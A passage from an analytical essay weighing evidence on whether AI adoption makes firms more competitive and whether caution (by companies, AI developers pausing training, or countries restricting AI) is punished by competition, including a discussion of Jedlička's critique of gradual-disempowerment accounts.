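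One way round the problem is to compare each firm with itself over time. This removes lasting differences between firms, so AI doesn't look good merely because companies that were always well run adopted it. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) followed 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025. They took the passages about AI from each company's annual report to the financial regulator and had a language model score them from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). They then tested whether a company's results changed as its score rose, after allowing for anything that affected all companies in the same year.

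Outside the technology sector, a company's profit margin was about 2.7 percentage points lower when it was trying out AI in particular products or processes than when it showed no sign of using AI. When AI was deeply embedded, the margin was about 12.6 points higher than with no sign of use. Yu and colleagues call this pattern a J-curve, in which firms pay for data systems and reorganization first and benefit later. Technology companies' margins showed no early dip and were about five points higher at the highest level of AI use. Revenue per employee, the study's measure of productivity, had no clear connection with AI use in either group.

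The 12.6-point figure deserves suspicion, and Yu and colleagues claim only a correlation. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached the top score. A new chief executive might improve a company's margin and its use of AI at the same time, and comparing the company with its own past wouldn't separate the executive's effect from AI's. Companies may also adopt AI because they expect good years ahead.

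The scoring is also partly circular. A firm earns a 5 only if AI is a core part of its "strategy and financial performance", and a firm with rising profits has more performance to credit to AI in its annual report than one with falling profits. The score therefore partly reflects the outcome it is supposed to explain, and some of the gain at the top of the scale may come from the definition.

A study cited in Castellacci's review accounts more directly for which firms choose to use AI. Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli distinguished firms that develop their own AI from firms that buy it. Both kinds were more productive than other firms, but only the developers' advantage remained after they controlled for that choice.

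| Evidence | Measure | Users of AI compared with others | Allowance for stronger firms adopting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS | Revenue growth | 68% of frequent users grew, against 37% of rare or non-users | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Profit margin | Higher with deep use, after an early dip outside technology | Compares each firm with itself |
| Yu and colleagues | Revenue per employee | No clear difference | Compares each firm with itself |
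| Yu and colleagues | Number of staff | With deep use, about 20% higher outside technology and 36% higher within it | Compares each firm with itself, but larger firms may simply adopt first |
| Calvino and Fontanelli, in Castellacci | Productivity | Higher for developers, no lasting advantage for buyers | Controls for which firms adopt |

The result for buyers matters most to arguments about AI risk, because a typical firm decides whether to buy AI, not whether to build it. If buyers gain nothing measurable in productivity, a firm that declines to buy has so far lost little by that measure. But the averages may hide exceptions. Castellacci describes how the accounting and consulting firm KPMG bought an assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to 200,000 pages of KPMG's past project records. Coding errors reportedly fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety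 minutes a day. The advantage in such a case comes from combining the assistant with records that competitors can't buy. A study that only measures whether a firm uses AI will average such a case with thousands of ordinary subscriptions.

### The missing evidence on closure

The claim that cautious firms will disappear has much weaker support than the claim that they will grow more slowly. Yu and colleagues can say little about it because they studied members of the S&P 500, an index of successful companies. The index usually replaces more than a dozen members a year, so a full ten-year record would include well over 600 companies. Their sample has 510, which suggests that many of the companies that dropped out are missing. The sample would make AI look safer than it was if some of the missing companies spent heavily on it and failed, or less necessary if they ignored it.

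The nearest substitute for data on closure is research on financial distress. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) reviews studies with mixed findings. In some, AI reduces a firm's financial risk by helping it recruit, borrow and raise productivity. But adopting AI may encourage managers to take bigger risks. Distress is also a poor stand-in for closure, as the zombie firms and friendly takeovers described earlier showed.

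Rohde gives a reason to expect that firms that do well on growth may do badly on survival. When AI produces work that looks finished, managers may conclude that they no longer need the people who used to do it, and stop hiring beginners. Output holds up and costs fall, but the firm loses the people who understand its older systems and trains nobody to replace them. This becomes obvious only when something breaks. Rohde offers this as a theory, supported mainly by studies of programming, and has no data on firms that went through the whole process. If it is right, a firm could be the most profitable in its trade for five years and then turn out to be the least able to survive a crisis.

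A proper test would start with similar firms before any of them adopted AI, follow them all for years, and record why any of them closed. It would also have to separate firms by what they used AI for. Of the 44 studies in Castellacci's review, only four recorded what the AI was used for. Managers' predictions are a weak substitute for such a test. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

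### Caution among the companies that build AI

The measures also give different results for the companies that spend most on AI. According to Yu and colleagues, Google expected at the start of 2026 to invest $175 billion to $185 billion that year, about twice as much as in 2025. Meta expected to invest $115 billion to $135 billion, up from $72 billion, and Amazon about $200 billion. Such spending reduces a company's cash at once but its reported profit only gradually, as the equipment loses value. A builder of data centres can therefore have a high profit margin in a year when it pays most of its cash to suppliers. As with the delivery company that sold at a loss, growth alone doesn't show whether the spending will pay off.

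Of the seven technology giants that investors call the "Magnificent Seven", Apple is the only one that hasn't scored 5 for AI every year since 2023, and its investment hasn't jumped as the others' has. In June 2025 its share price fell after its AI announcements disappointed investors. When investors began to worry about an AI bubble at the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, Apple's shares held up better than those of several rivals. If fitness means market value, caution made Apple less fit in June 2025 but fitter once investors began to worry about a bubble.

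Market value also reflects investors' approval as much as a company's performance. Yu and colleagues mention Allbirds, a shoe company whose shares rose by more than 600% after it announced that it would become "NewBird AI". Align Technology, which makes dental products, and Paycom, a software company, both increased their use of AI, but their valuations fell sharply because of weak demand at one and slower customer growth at the other. These two companies accounted for much of an apparent link between deep AI use and low valuations outside the technology sector.

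An AI developer can also hold back by suspending the training of a new model or declining to release it. A short pause is a weak test of the argument that competitive pressure makes such restraint too damaging for a company. Suppose a developer and its rivals all double their revenue every year, and the developer starts with 30% of the market. If a pause delays all its later growth by two weeks, its revenue at any date is 2.6% lower than it would have been, and its market share falls to 29.4%. Ordinary variation from quarter to quarter could easily hide a loss of that size. A three-month delay would cut its revenue by 16% and its share to 26.5%, which would be much easier to see.

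Even these losses would take time to appear, because a company that stops training its next model can keep selling its current one. Someone who checked sales a month after the pause might see no effect and conclude too early that pausing did no harm. Selection bias could also hide the losses. A developer is most likely to pause when its newest model is powerful enough to worry it. If the developers with the strongest models pause most often, they may keep their lead afterwards, and pausing will look harmless even if it hurt them.

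The calculation leaves out two effects that could change the result. If customers build their own software around whichever model is ahead, a small delay could leave a developer with too few users to attract more, and its loss would then grow. But customers who worry about unreliable systems might prefer a developer that has shown it will wait. Which effect is larger depends on the customers, who are part of the environment in which developers compete.

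### Opposition as part of the environment

People can change that environment deliberately. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving this out. His main targets are the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both describe feedback between the economy, culture and the state. Jedlička objects that in both accounts the feedback always makes matters worse, and the spread of AI never provokes enough opposition to slow it down.

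Jedlička thinks history makes this implausible. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opposition to AI already includes hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and strikes by American screenwriters and others who wanted rules on its use. He adds that the workers under threat are now often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. He also expects the European Union's tradition of protecting workers and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy to produce different results from the American approach, so he doubts disempowerment would be as uniform across the world as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

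In terms of fitness, he is saying that the advantage a firm gets from relying on AI depends on how others respond. Lawmakers can fine a practice, buyers can avoid it, employees can refuse to work with it and investors can withhold money. Conduct that succeeded last year may then fail this year, just as a subsidized firm can become unfit when the subsidy ends.

A small extension of the replicator equation shows how strong the opposition has to be. Let p be the share of the market held by firms that hand their main decisions to AI, and let a be their advantage in yearly growth over other firms before anyone objects. Suppose opposition reduces that advantage by b × p, so that it grows as the practice spreads:

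dp/dt = p(1 − p)(a − bp)

The table starts with 20% of the market and an advantage of ten percentage points, so a is 0.10.

| Strength of opposition | Share after 20 years | Share after 50 years | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 65% | 97% | 100% |
| Strong (b = 0.20) | 37% | 47% | 50% |

With strong opposition, the practice stops spreading at a/b, which is half the market. But if b is smaller than a, the bracket stays positive and the practice still takes over, though more slowly. So Jedlička has to show that resistance will become strong enough to cancel the whole advantage before the practice has spread everywhere.

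Jedlička's own examples leave room for doubt about this. He grants that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", employees, suppliers and owners who depend on AI companies and would defend them politically. As that bloc grew, b could shrink. Kulveit and colleagues make the related point that strikes work best when employers need the strikers, and protests work best when governments need their citizens. If AI removes those needs, opposition may weaken just as people have most reason to oppose it. Jedlička's criticism is therefore strongest for the next few years, while firms and governments still depend on workers, voters and customers.

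### Whether the rules can survive

If opponents win a law that makes handing decisions to AI unprofitable, defenders of the competitive argument can reply that the law must now survive competition between countries, as firms had to in the market. Rohde observes that when governments treat AI as a source of national advantage, restraint becomes politically harder, even where the technology works badly and does serious social harm. Jedlička himself expects rivalry between states and fragmented institutions to keep the world from settling on a single set of rules.

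The strength of this reply depends on whether fitness means keeping up with other countries or only continuing to exist. Imagine two countries with equal economies. One restricts AI by law and grows by 2% a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 4%. After 35 years, the second economy is about twice the size of the first. The cautious country has clearly lost by relative growth, but its own economy has doubled. Conquest of whole countries has also been rare since 1945, so the gap alone doesn't force it to give up its law. The law disappears only if voters or leaders find the gap intolerable, or if the stronger country uses its power to demand a change.

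The cautious country also has some influence over its rival's firms, because it can apply its law to everyone who sells there. A foreign company then has to comply or give up the market. That market is half of the two countries' combined economy at the start but only about a third after 35 years, so foreign companies have less to lose by staying away. If restricting AI prevented costly accidents, the gap in growth would be smaller or might not exist, but a government would have to pass the law before finding out.

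Countries could also restrict AI together. Like the two shops, two countries might both be better off if they agreed to hold back, but each could gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Shopkeepers can see whether each other's lights are on, but to find out whether a rival is training a forbidden model, a government needs inspections that the rival will accept.
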